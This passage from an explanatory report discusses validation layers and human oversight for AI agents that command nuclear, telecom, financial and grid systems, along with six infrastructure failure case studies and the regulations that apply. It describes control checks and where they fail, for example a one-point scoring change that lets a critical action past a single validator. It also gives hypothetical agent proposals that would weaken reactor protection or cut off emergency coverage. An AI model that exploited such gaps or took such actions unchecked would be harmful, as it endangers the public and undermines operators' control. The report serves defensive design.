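The AI adviser can still affect protection through the operator. Suppose four channels measure coolant temperature, and the reactor shuts down if any two read too high. Channel C reads 2°C above the others. The adviser attributes the difference to sensor drift and recommends that the operator bypass the channel. If the operator does so, two of the remaining three channels would have to read too high for the reactor to shut down.

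If each channel has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that protection fails rises from about 4 in a million to about 300 in a million. A shared cause of failure would raise both figures. It could also make the advice wrong. If a technician miscalibrated the other three sensors in the same way, channel C would be the only correct one.

A validation layer should check this advice against the plant's licence conditions, which limit how many channels can be out of service and for how long. It should also require an engineer to test channel C with a separate instrument before any bypass. The AI system should not have permission to change a protection setting or bypass a channel. Nuclear regulators have published guidance on AI, but the practice of separating protection systems from other plant systems is much older.

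Shutting down a nuclear reactor stops the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat. A day after shutdown, a reactor that was producing 3,000 MW of heat still produces roughly 15 MW. The fallback therefore has to keep the cooling running.

### Telecoms: Guard Rail Validation

Mobile networks change their own settings constantly, and most changes are minor. A validation layer that fully reviewed each one would be slow and expensive. *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (Sharma, July 2026) proposes matching the amount of checking to the risk. Sharma works for Ericsson, which makes network equipment.

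The check sits between an AI agent's output and the software that turns it into a change on the live network. It first gives each decision a score:

S = Σ wᵢ × dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the decision's rating on one of six properties, and wᵢ is that property's weight. In Sharma's example, an energy-saving agent proposes to switch off a cell, the zone covered by one radio transmitter, because nobody is using it. But it is the only cell in the area that carries emergency services.

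| Property | Possible rating | Weight | Rating for this cell | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope, from one element to the whole network | 1 to 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Type of action, from reading data to shutdown | 0 to 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Service affected, from simple sensors to emergency services | 1 to 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Autonomy of the agent | 0 to 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Difficulty of reversing the action | 0 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
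| Unusual pattern of recent actions | 0 to 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | Maximum 21 points | | | 13 |

The last property catches problems that don't show up in any single decision, such as an agent that keeps reversing its own changes or several agents that suddenly adjust the same setting. The management software looks up the type of action itself instead of relying on the agent's description.

The score then determines the check:

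| Score | Level | Check before the action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Low | None, but the system logs the decision |
| 5 to 8 | Medium | Comparison with fixed limits, such as a permitted range of transmitter power |
| 9 to 12 | High | Approval from one independent validator |
| 13 or more | Critical | Approval from two of three validators, or all of them if emergency services are affected |

A validator can be a learned model or a set of rules, but it must differ from the agent in design, training data or method. Its output can be agree, disagree or uncertain. For the emergency cell, a rule-based validator agrees because the cell has no traffic. A learned model and a coverage check both disagree, so the system blocks the action and notifies an operator.

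The result depends on a single point in the score. If the operator had classified the agent as supervised instead of autonomous, the score would have been 12 and one validator would have been enough. If that validator had been the first one, the cell would have gone out of service. If the records had listed the cell as carrying only ordinary mobile broadband, the score would have been 10. Sharma acknowledges that small changes in the weights can move a decision to another level, and recommends that operators first run the system in a mode that only logs decisions.

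With the default weights, any network change by a fully autonomous agent scores above the low level. Its least risky change scores 1 + 1 + 1.5 + 2 = 5.5, which already requires a comparison with fixed limits. This seems sensible, because that comparison takes little computation.

Sharma gives two different rules for high-risk decisions when no validator is available. In one passage, the system must refer the decision to an operator, but in another it falls back to comparing the decision with fixed limits. A decision to switch off the emergency cell could easily pass that comparison, because switching off an idle cell is a normal action.

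After validation, the system looks for conflicts among decisions waiting to execute. Two decisions conflict if they move the same setting in opposite directions, or if one activates something that the other deactivates. The system ranks them by the importance of the service, then by urgency, the agent's past reliability and the operator's rules. If they are still tied, the earlier one takes priority. The other decision waits, fails or goes to an operator.

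This method finds only direct conflicts. Two agents that change different cells can still interfere with each other's signals, and Sharma leaves such cases to future work. On a grid, the method would also miss two agents that overload one line by adjusting different generators.

Controllers that must act within about a second get a reduced version of the validation layer. It compares actions with stored limits, refers doubtful ones to the full system and looks for unusual patterns only afterwards.

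Sharma reports no experiment. The evaluation consists of two tables that match the design's features to known threats and to articles of the EU AI Act. The emergency cell is a constructed example. Nobody has measured how many harmful decisions the system would stop, how many safe ones it would block or how long it would take.

A grid operator could use a similar score to decide which proposals need a person's approval. The score would be a poor substitute for a consequence check, because the same switch can be harmless at night and cause an overload at 6 p.m.

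When a check blocks a change, a phone network usually keeps working as before. Switching off faulty equipment is riskier, because customers may be unable to make emergency calls and engineers may lose the remote access they need for repairs, as happened in the 2022 Rogers outage in Canada.

### Finance: the Market Access Rule

Since July 2011, US brokers have had a legal duty to check automated orders before they execute. The duty comes from Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity without any check, a practice known as naked access.

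The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The rule therefore requires the broker's controls to:

1. reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit;
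2. reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates;
3. reject orders that break rules which apply before a trade, or that involve securities the customer may not trade;
4. restrict access to authorised people and accounts;
5. send surveillance staff an immediate report of every executed trade.

The SEC gives the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders cost $4,000, so a credit limit cannot distinguish them. Checking the entered price against the current market price would stop the mistaken order.

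The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks. It can buy the software, but the supplier must be independent of the customer, and only the broker's own staff can decide to change a limit. The SEC argued that a customer in charge of the checks "would be policing itself". The one exception is that a customer that is a registered broker and knows the final client better can take over some regulatory checks under a written contract, but not the financial limits. The first broker remains responsible. It must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

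Some firms objected that the checks would delay orders enough to make certain fast trading strategies unworkable. The SEC accepted that drawback for the sake of safer markets. In June 2026, it proposed repealing a separate rule on trading prices. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026), the proposal includes conforming amendments to the Market Access Rule.

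A legal duty to have a check does not ensure that the check is good. *Market Access Rule*, a summary of inspection findings from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, describes firms that set unreasonable limits or excluded some types of order from their price checks. Some used separate control systems without adding up a customer's activity across them. Others relied on vendors' tools without understanding how they worked. The market access rule was already in force when Knight Capital suffered its huge trading loss in 2012.

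Much of the rule could apply to a grid. A utility or system operator would control the validation layer and its limits, rather than the AI vendor or the aggregator whose commands the layer checks. Every command would have to go through the check, and a named executive would certify it each year. FINRA also recommends a process for returning temporarily raised limits to their original values, which would suit an agent that gets extra authority during a storm.

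The rule's treatment of combined risk would also be useful. In the SEC's example, a customer with a $1 million limit trades on five exchanges. The broker can allow $200,000 on each, but cannot raise the limit on one exchange just because the customer has not used the limit on another. The shared 300 MW cap on five aggregators would work the same way. Brokers must also count orders as soon as the orders enter the market, before anyone knows whether they will execute, although brokers may discount those that are unlikely to. A validation layer that reserves line capacity as soon as it approves an action follows the same principle.

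But the limits are far simpler in finance. A broker knows the exact size of each order and can add up a customer's exposure in dollars. On a grid, the effect of 60 MW depends on where it enters the network, so a fixed cap on each command could not replace a power-flow calculation.

Rejecting an order also leaves the market much as it was, and an exchange can cancel some obviously mistaken trades afterwards, but a blackout cannot be undone. The Market Access Rule needs no fallback that trades on the customer's behalf, whereas a grid rule would have to require a fallback.

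## Which past failures a validation layer would have stopped

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, a year after the Market Access Rule began requiring US brokers to check automated orders. Five other failures also have detailed public investigations: the Rogers telecoms outage of 2022, CrowdStrike's faulty software update of 2024, and blackouts in North America in 2003, Chile in 2025, and Spain and Portugal in 2025. Ordinary programs, relays and people caused all six failures, and none depended on a decision by an AI system, but an AI agent could send many of the same commands to the same equipment. In each case, a validation layer might have stopped the failure, reduced the harm, made no difference or made things worse.

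### Knight Capital: a check in the wrong place

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician missed one server and nobody reviewed the work. That server still held Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched it on. In 2005, Knight had moved the part of the program that counted completed trades, without testing Power Peg again. As a result, when flagged orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, Power Peg kept sending orders to exchanges after the customers' orders had been filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

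Knight checked for erroneous orders, but mostly before they reached the router. The 212 orders were genuine, so they passed those checks. A price limit inside the router did not apply to them because they arrived before the market opened. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control would have stopped the failure almost at once. If a customer wanted 500 shares and the router had already bought 500, the control would have blocked the next order.

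A limit that stopped trading once the account's total exceeded it would have reduced Knight's loss. The unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. If these positions grew at a steady pace, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit within a second.

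Knight's staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. A validation layer that automatically restored the previous software after a fault would have had the same effect. The safe fallback was to disconnect the router, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so.

### Rogers: a risk rating that fell with each success

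On 8 July 2022, Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, was in the sixth of seven phases of a network upgrade. At 4:43 a.m., its staff removed a filter that limited how much routing information one group of routers passed to the core routers. The core routers began to fail within two minutes, and more than 12 million customers lost service. Many could not reach emergency services. Most customers had no service until that evening or the next morning.

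Rogers already matched the amount of checking to the risk, as Sharma proposes for AI agents. According to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), Rogers first rated the upgrade as high risk and later changes as medium. Its algorithm took earlier successes into account and rated the sixth phase as low, so staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory or get approval from more senior people. An audit of the change also missed the error.

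Five successes are weak evidence of safety. If p is the chance that a phase fails, the highest value consistent with five successes at 95% confidence comes from:

(1 − p)⁵ = 0.05

This gives p = 0.45, so a 45% chance of failure in each phase was still consistent with the record. The calculation also assumes that every phase was equally risky, but removing this filter was far more dangerous than a routine change. Widening an AI agent's authority step by step could repeat Rogers's mistake if success at easy tasks led people to check harder ones less.

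Xona Partners found that the core routers had no limit on how much routing information they would accept, and that such a limit could have prevented the outage. The limit would have applied whatever the rating. A laboratory test might also have revealed the problem, but only if it reproduced the live network closely enough.

The outage lasted so long partly because Rogers's engineers relied on the failed network to reach their equipment and on Rogers phones to talk to each other. They took about 14 hours to find the cause, and at first suspected a different change made in the same maintenance period. A validation layer that released risky changes one at a time, and checked the effect of each before releasing the next, would have made the cause easier to find.

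### CrowdStrike: a validator with a wrong definition

CrowdStrike's security software receives frequent small files that describe suspicious behaviour on a computer. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to a Microsoft figure in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The software includes learned models, but CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) states that these files are separate from those models.

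Each file contains criteria that the software compares with values from the computer. The definition for this file type listed 21 values, but the software supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's Content Validator checked the new file against the definition and approved it. The computers then crashed when they tried to read the missing 21st value. As with the wrong line rating in the three-bus example, the command and the check relied on the same false record.

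The mismatch had existed since February, but several updates went out safely before the one that failed. Those earlier updates and all 12 automated test cases used a wildcard for the 21st value. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never had to read that value.

Running each new file on a few test computers would very probably have prevented the crash, because the faulty file would have crashed them at the next system event of the relevant type. CrowdStrike had tested one file of this type but did not run every later one. A staged release that began with 1% of the affected computers could have limited the crash to about 85,000 of them.

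A check inside the software would have stopped the failure even after the validator's mistake. On 25 July, CrowdStrike added such a check, which prevents the software from reading beyond the last value it has. It also corrected the definition mismatch, changed the validator and introduced staged releases. These are the company's own findings, though it hired two outside firms to review the code and the fault.

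### North America, 2003: no command to refuse

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003). It began in the Ohio service area of a utility called FirstEnergy. At 2:14 p.m., FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working, and its operators did not notice. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of its high-voltage lines touched trees and tripped, although each was carrying less than its rating. Shortly before 4:06, a relay disconnected a fourth line, Sammis-Star, and the failure spread across the region within minutes.

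A second control centre, at MISO, which coordinated reliability in the area, should have seen the danger. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that MISO's state estimator could not assess the grid for most of the period from 12:37 to 3:34. The causes were human error and the loss of a line in a neighbouring area at 2:02, which the estimator did not account for correctly.

Simple data checks might have helped in this blackout, though a consequence check or permission check would not have stopped it, because nobody sent a harmful command. The alarm software could have sent a test message every minute to a separate program that warned operators after two missing messages. FirstEnergy would then have known about the fault by about 2:16, nearly 50 minutes before the first of the three lines tripped. A limit on the age of the state estimate would also have warned MISO that its view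 of the grid was out of date.

The operators would still have had to act. After the third line tripped, their only remaining option was probably to disconnect customers drawing at least 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron. A validation layer that refused all load shedding would have blocked that step.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report* (2004) concluded that the blackout was preventable and sorted its causes into four groups: poor understanding of the system, poor awareness of its condition, inadequate tree trimming and inadequate diagnostic support from reliability coordinators. Data checks mainly address awareness and diagnostic support. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) held people and organisations responsible and did not treat the failed alarm software or the trees as causes in themselves. A warning at 2:16 would have helped only if operators knew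 how to respond.

### Chile, 2025: protection that disconnected a healthy line

The blackout that left almost all of Chile without power on 25 February 2025 started on a 500 kV line with two circuits. The relays on the line used differential protection, which compares the current entering one end with the current leaving the other. The two are almost equal unless the line has a fault, which creates a large difference.

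The comparison needs a communication channel between the ends of the line and an accurate common time. In the grid coordinator's report (Coordinador Eléctrico Nacional, 2025), the line's owner, Interchile, says the relays' differential function operated unexpectedly at 3:15 p.m., while the relays were resynchronising during an attempt to restore the channel.

A timing error shows how this kind of protection can mistake a healthy line for a faulty one. On a 50 Hz grid, one millisecond is 18 degrees of a cycle. If the relay compares two equal currents with that error, the apparent difference is:

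2 × sin(18° / 2) ≈ 0.31

This is 31% of the line's current, although no current is missing. Interchile's account does not establish that the Chilean relays made this particular error.

A central validation layer would have been too slow to stop the trip, but a check inside the relays might have stopped it. The relays could have suspended the differential function until their clocks agreed, while other protection guarded the line. If an engineer or a program started the recovery by command, a permission check could also have required somebody to disable the trip function first.

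The protection of both circuits used the faulty function, so one problem could disconnect the whole line. An N-1 study that treats each circuit as a separate element does not test this common-cause failure. A consequence check could treat the two circuits as one element and limit their combined flow to what the rest of the grid could take over. That might have reduced the blackout, but it would also have restricted transfers of cheap power on ordinary days.

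Responsibility for the failure's spread was still disputed after the event. The journalist Peña reported that Chile's electricity regulator had brought charges against the coordinator's board and eight companies. An academic team commissioned by the coordinator also investigated why the failure spread.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025: voltage control that was too slow

The blackout of 28 April 2025 was the first in Europe to result from a cascade of excessive voltage. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European transmission operators, power began to swing back and forth across the grid shortly after noon. Operators in Spain and France damped these oscillations, but their measures reduced the load on transmission lines and raised the voltage. The measures included reducing exports from Spain to France and connecting more lines in southern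 Spain, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 MW disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency falls and Iberia loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have all disconnected |

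Spain lost 2,010 MW of generation in 20 seconds. Many generators had been absorbing reactive power, which keeps the voltage down, so each disconnection raised the voltage further. As with the Virginia data centres, protection systems meant for individual sites spread the disturbance.

Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV grid, whereas Portugal's limit was 420 kV. *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* (Meyer-Tien) reports that generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV. At Spain's limit, the grid could therefore be within 5 kV of a cascade or have no margin at all.

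A consequence check on the measures against the oscillations would probably have approved them, because the resulting voltage was still within the permitted range. The check might also have relied on the false assumption that every generator met its obligations, which the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), said it used in its daily calculations. ENTSO-E's experts found that some conventional generators did not provide the required voltage support. Red Eléctrica (2026), which has an interest in the point, later stressed that every analysis had shown the grid meeting its security criteria.

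A data check could have compared the reactive power each generator was supposed to absorb with what it did absorb. pv magazine reports that operators could not monitor this gap in real time. If ten power stations should each absorb 100 megavars but absorb only 60, the grid has 400 megavars less voltage support than modeled. An alert about such a gap might have led operators to bring in more support earlier.

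Limits on how fast generators change output could also have reduced the disturbance. Many renewable plants kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their active power. Suppose a solar plant absorbs 20 megavars while producing 100 MW. If its owner halves its output, it absorbs only 10 megavars, and the drop in absorption raises the voltage. ENTSO-E's experts found that some plants changed output almost as abruptly as a switch opening. As with the car chargers, the limit would have to cover all the plants together.

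But the most urgent need was for faster action. Spanish operators manually switched shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, and only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32. According to Power Magazine, operators had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations had lowered the voltage. There was no time to reconnect them all. Extra human approval for each reactor would have lengthened the delay. Automatic switching might have helped, but it would be a control rather than a validation check.

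Automatic load shedding, the existing emergency control, did not help either. It started when the frequency fell, but ENTSO-E's experts concluded that it could not stop a blackout caused by excessive voltage. Bialek (2026) adds that disconnecting customers also removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, which raised the voltage again. By then the grid probably could not have been saved. UKERC, a British energy research centre, quotes the conclusion of ENTSO-E's panel that more energy stored in rotating machines would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of Europe.

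### How hindsight flatters the checks

It is easy to describe a check that would have stopped a past failure, because investigators know which detail mattered, such as the eighth server or the 21st value. Designing a check that will stop the next failure is much harder, because designers have to choose beforehand which of thousands of possible faults to check for.

In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk had kept using test data after an exercise. Knight fixed that problem but did not look for other ways it could send wrong orders. The SEC criticised it for responding to incidents with changes that would prevent only an exact repeat.

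Accident reports also leave out false rejections. Suppose a telecoms company makes 10,000 network changes a year, five of them dangerous, and a check catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also flags 2% of the safe ones. It would flag four or five dangerous changes and about 200 safe ones, so only about one warning in 45 would be right. Staff could easily start overriding the check, and an investigation after the next outage would describe the correct warning they ignored.

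Knight's staff missed warnings. Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC is probably right that acting on them could have prevented the loss, but it knew in hindsight which e-mails to look for.

Even long investigations left some questions open. Xona Partners could not tell whether an automatic return to the previous settings would have helped Rogers. They judged that Rogers's new rating algorithm would have classified the fatal change as high risk, but added that its quality would only become clear in use. On Iberia, experts still disagreed a year later about the effect of the measures against the oscillations, which a validation layer would have had minutes to predict. ENTSO-E's experts considered the measures successful,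 while EPRI found almost no damping in the periods it analysed and called them relatively ineffective.

The six cases are also all failures. They leave out the accidents that similar checks prevented and the days when a check would have blocked a necessary action, so the number of favourable verdicts is not a success rate.

### Harmful commands and missing actions

At Knight, Rogers and CrowdStrike, specific instructions caused the damage, and refusing them would have left a working system in place. Checks are most likely to help in such cases. In the Ohio control rooms, the harm grew because people did not know they needed to act. In Iberia, voltage control was slow and many settings were poor. The Chilean relays acted on their own. These three failures could not have been prevented by refusing a command, because someone needed to trim the trees, switch on the reactors or correct the relays.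 An AI system that proposed the right action early might have helped more than any check on its proposals.

The table shows whether a well-designed check at each of the five places would have stopped the failure. "Perhaps" means the outcome would have depended on how people responded or on facts the investigations left uncertain.

| Type of failure | Data | Predicted consequence | Permission | Equipment | Fleet or whole system |
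|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program repeats valid orders (Knight) | Not stopped | Stopped | Perhaps stopped, by a second reviewer | Made worse by restoring old code | Reduced, by a cap on the total |
| Dangerous change with a low risk rating (Rogers) | Not stopped | Perhaps stopped, by a laboratory test | Perhaps stopped, with a correct rating | Stopped, by an overload limit | Perhaps reduced, by one change at a time |
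| Update that matches a wrong definition (CrowdStrike) | Stopped, by counting the real inputs | Stopped, by running the file | Not stopped | Stopped, by a limit in the software | Reduced, by a staged release |
| Operators unaware of line failures (North America) | Perhaps stopped | Not stopped | Made worse if it blocked load shedding | Not stopped | Perhaps reduced, by a working regional view |
| Relays disconnect a healthy line (Chile) | Perhaps stopped, inside the relays | Perhaps reduced, by a lower flow limit | Perhaps stopped, if a command began the recovery | Not stopped, as protection was at fault | Not stopped |
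| Slow and weak voltage control (Iberia) | Perhaps reduced | Not stopped | Made worse if it delayed the reactors | Made worse by early disconnections | Perhaps reduced, by limits on output changes |

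## What law and regulators already require

Since 2011, US brokers have had to check every automated order before it executes. The rules that matter most for grids, NERC's reliability standards and the EU's AI Act, do not require such a check on commands to equipment. They mainly regulate organisations' staffing, procedures and records, and in some cases require a system to be tested before use. A utility could comply with nearly all of these rules without a validation layer.

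### Assessing the grid every 30 minutes

NERC's mandatory standard TOP-001-6, *Transmission Operations*, covers companies that run transmission networks, balance supply and demand, operate generators or distribute power. Each transmission operator must ensure that a Real-time Assessment takes place at least once every 30 minutes. The assessment evaluates the current state of the grid and the states that could follow an outage, much like an N-1 study. If it shows that the grid is over a limit, the operator must start its plan to correct the problem.

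The standard does not require anyone to test an action before taking it. Suppose an assessment at 10:00 finds the grid in the two-line example compliant, because the northern line would carry 430 MW if the southern line failed and its limit is 435 MW. At 10:01, an AI agent moves 60 MW of generation back to the west to save money. As before, half of that would flow on the northern line after the outage, bringing it to 460 MW, which is 25 MW over the limit. Flow readings would still look normal because both lines are working. The next assessment is not due until 10:30, and an agent that acts every five minutes could act five more times before then. Many control centres run these calculations every few minutes and would notice the problem sooner, but TOP-001 does not require them to run the calculations that often.

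Another NERC standard, TOP-002, requires transmission operators to analyse whether the next day's planned operations would break a limit. The law therefore requires a consequence check for switching planned for tomorrow, but not for the same switching ordered this afternoon. The EU's System Operation Guideline, a 2017 regulation, goes a little further by requiring a transmission operator that prepares a corrective action affecting its neighbours to assess the impact together with them. This duty applies whether a person or a program suggested the action, but not to actions whose effects stay within one operator's network.

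TOP-001 does require a check by the recipient of an instruction. A generator's operator must obey an Operating Instruction unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. If it cannot comply, it must inform the transmission operator. In the earlier example, the eastern power station could deliver only 50 of the 60 MW. Its operator would have had to report this, and the control room would have learned that the real change differed from the one it had assessed.

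This protection probably does not extend to an AI agent's commands. NERC's glossary defines an Operating Instruction as a command by operating personnel, so a target that software sends by itself is arguably not one. The power station would then have no clear duty under this rule to obey the command or report a shortfall. NERC's communication rules have the same problem, because they require documented protocols for the personnel who issue and receive Operating Instructions. When one person gives another a spoken instruction, the recipient repeats it so that the sender can correct any mistake. A utility would have to design an equivalent for software, such as having the power station send back the target it has accepted.

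### Duties on data and records

Transmission operators must have redundant, separately routed equipment for exchanging data inside their main control centre, and must test the redundancy at least every 90 days. If a test fails, they must begin repairs within two hours. The redundancy protects against a broken link but not against a frozen meter, which would send the same wrong reading along both routes.

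NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* requires operators to have a procedure for handling the quality of the data in their assessments, and a separate monitor that warns them if their alarm software stops working. FirstEnergy had no such monitor in 2003. Under TOP-001, operators must now also tell their reliability coordinator about any unplanned failure of monitoring tools that lasts 30 minutes or more. FirstEnergy's first line tripped about 50 minutes after its alarms failed, so the two rules together could have given its reliability coordinator, MISO, about 20 minutes' notice.

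Wrong line ratings are harder to deal with. The FAC-008 standard requires owners to determine ratings by a documented method. If two companies hold different limits for the same part of the grid, TOP-001 requires the transmission operator to use the stricter one. If one company rated line 1-3 at 120 MW and the other at 80 MW, the operator would have to use 80 MW. But this rule would not catch the error if both companies had copied the same wrong rating.

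Grid operators must still assess the grid when their software fails. NERC has issued guidance on completing a Real-time Assessment after losing the contingency program or the whole energy management system. A utility that used a learned model for these assessments would likewise need another way to do them if the model failed.

### Certified operators and software that acts

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires companies to staff each real-time position that controls the bulk grid with a certified System Operator. A transmission certificate covers five areas, including emergency operations, protection, and voltage control. Uncertified personnel may do reliability-related tasks only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who has "ultimate responsibility" for how those tasks are done.

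That footnote is about people, and how it applies to an AI agent is open to argument. A utility might treat the agent as a tool, like automatic generation control, and hold the certified operator responsible for its results. A stricter regulator might say the agent is doing the operator's job without a certificate. Under either reading, the position needs a certified person, so a control room run only by an AI agent would violate the standard.

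The standard does not require that person to review the agent's decisions. An operator would satisfy it whether they had 20 seconds or four minutes for each proposal. Its penalty table lists leaving a position without a certified operator as a severe violation, but has no entry for approving proposals without examining them. NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* requires a systematic training programme, to which a company could add practice in spotting bad AI advice.

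A November 2024 NERC white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations treats these tools as support for system operators, but a white paper cannot impose requirements. NERC's newer mandatory work related to AI covers cybersecurity and data centres as electricity customers.

### Cybersecurity rules as a check on permission

NERC's CIP standards restrict who and what can reach the computers that run the bulk grid. According to Mondaq, any system with access to those computers has to meet rules on access control, change management and vulnerability assessment. These rules could be difficult to meet with AI models that change often or work with little human oversight.

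How fully the rules cover an AI system depends partly on how quickly its failure would cause harm. To fall within NERC's definition of the most closely regulated devices, a device must be one whose failure or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes of when it was needed. An agent that adjusts generators every five minutes would very probably meet this test. A program that recommends tomorrow's switching might not, although its advice could do as much damage once an operator followed it.

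These are the NERC standards closest to a permission check, but their purpose is security. They can keep an unauthorised program away from a circuit breaker, but they don't stop an authorised one from opening the wrong line. Change management has the same limitation because it checks whether an update weakens security controls. A new version of a model could pass every one of these tests and still give worse advice about voltage.

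In March 2026, FERC approved 11 revised CIP standards, mainly so that companies can use virtual machines, which are software copies of physical computers (FERC, 2026). The order took effect on 26 May 2026, but NERC's implementation plan makes the standards mandatory only from the first calendar quarter that starts at least 24 months later, which would be 1 July 2028. Companies may adopt them sooner.

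FERC objected to an exception in the revised standards that could matter for AI. In 15 requirements, a company may skip a control that its system cannot perform and choose an equally effective substitute on its own. NERC's example is a sealed "black box" device with few settings. In nine of those requirements, the new exception replaces one that needed approval. FERC feared that regulators would no longer see how companies used the exception, so it ordered NERC to write clear criteria, make companies report each use and send FERC an annual summary. A vendor's sealed AI device might well qualify for the exception, so these reports could become one of the few ways regulators learn that such devices exist.

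### State commissions ask for inventories

State commissions regulate local utilities, including the distribution networks that NERC's standards mostly don't cover. As of August 2026, no state commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, according to Mondaq. Only Arizona had opened a formal inquiry, asking electric, gas and water utilities how they used AI in forecasting, procurement and planning. It expected to hold a workshop in October.

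New York went further on 17 September, when its Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file a written inventory of every use of AI in their operations by 16 November. The utilities must also disclose their policies and procedures. They must then report twice a year, and the commission will use the results to decide what rules it needs, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* quotes the commission's concern about "misconfiguration errors" and "functional brittleness", among other risks to safety and reliability.

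The commission plans to judge those procedures against "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks". This may reveal little about validation layers because, as *Beyond Task Success* pointed out, the best-known frameworks do not specify where software should block an unsafe action. A utility could score well by having a risk committee and an ethics policy even if its dispatch software accepted any command. The inventory would be more useful if it also recorded whether each system can send commands, what checks those commands and what takes over after a failure. Most of the uses that New York's regulators and utilities have mentioned so far, such as predicting outages and analysing drone pictures of vegetation, would not need such an entry.

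In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked the state's utility regulator to review utilities' use of AI, including the level of human oversight of each system and the protocols for its use, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). Keller (2026) reports in *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* that the petition cites statements by Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools. The petition itself imposes no requirements, and the regulator would have to act on it.

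### The EU AI Act and safety components

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 3 defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers property or people's health and safety.

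Recital 55 is narrower, although recitals only guide a law's interpretation and do not bind by themselves. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Examples include water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. The recital excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, so a learned program that only looks for intruders on a utility's network would fall outside this category. If the program also blocked commands that would overload a line, cybersecurity would no longer be its sole purpose.

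Read literally, the recital could place heavier duties on a check than on the proposer. A learned program that chooses generator outputs to meet demand cheaply is part of how the grid functions. A learned validator that blocks dangerous commands fits the recital better, because it protects the grid, which can run without it. The dispatch program could still count as a safety component under Article 3, since its failure might endanger people. Until courts or regulators settle the point, a utility would be unwise to assume that its proposer is exempt.

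A conventional consequence check may not count as an AI system. Recital 12 excludes software that only carries out rules defined by people, which seems to describe a power-flow calculation with fixed limits. An operator who builds the check from equations would avoid the high-risk duties for that part of the system and could verify the check more easily.

A further exemption covers systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they only do preparatory work for a human decision. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has to document why the exemption applies and register the system. A tool that sorts maintenance records would be a reasonable candidate, but one that recommends emergency switching would be a poor one because people can readily follow wrong advice.

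The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply to infrastructure safety components from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028.

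### What the high-risk duties require

Providers must manage risks throughout a system's life and test it before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance. For infrastructure systems, providers assess their own compliance without an outside body. Systems must record events automatically, be accurate enough for their purpose, and be resilient to faults. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve resilience but does not require a particular fallback.

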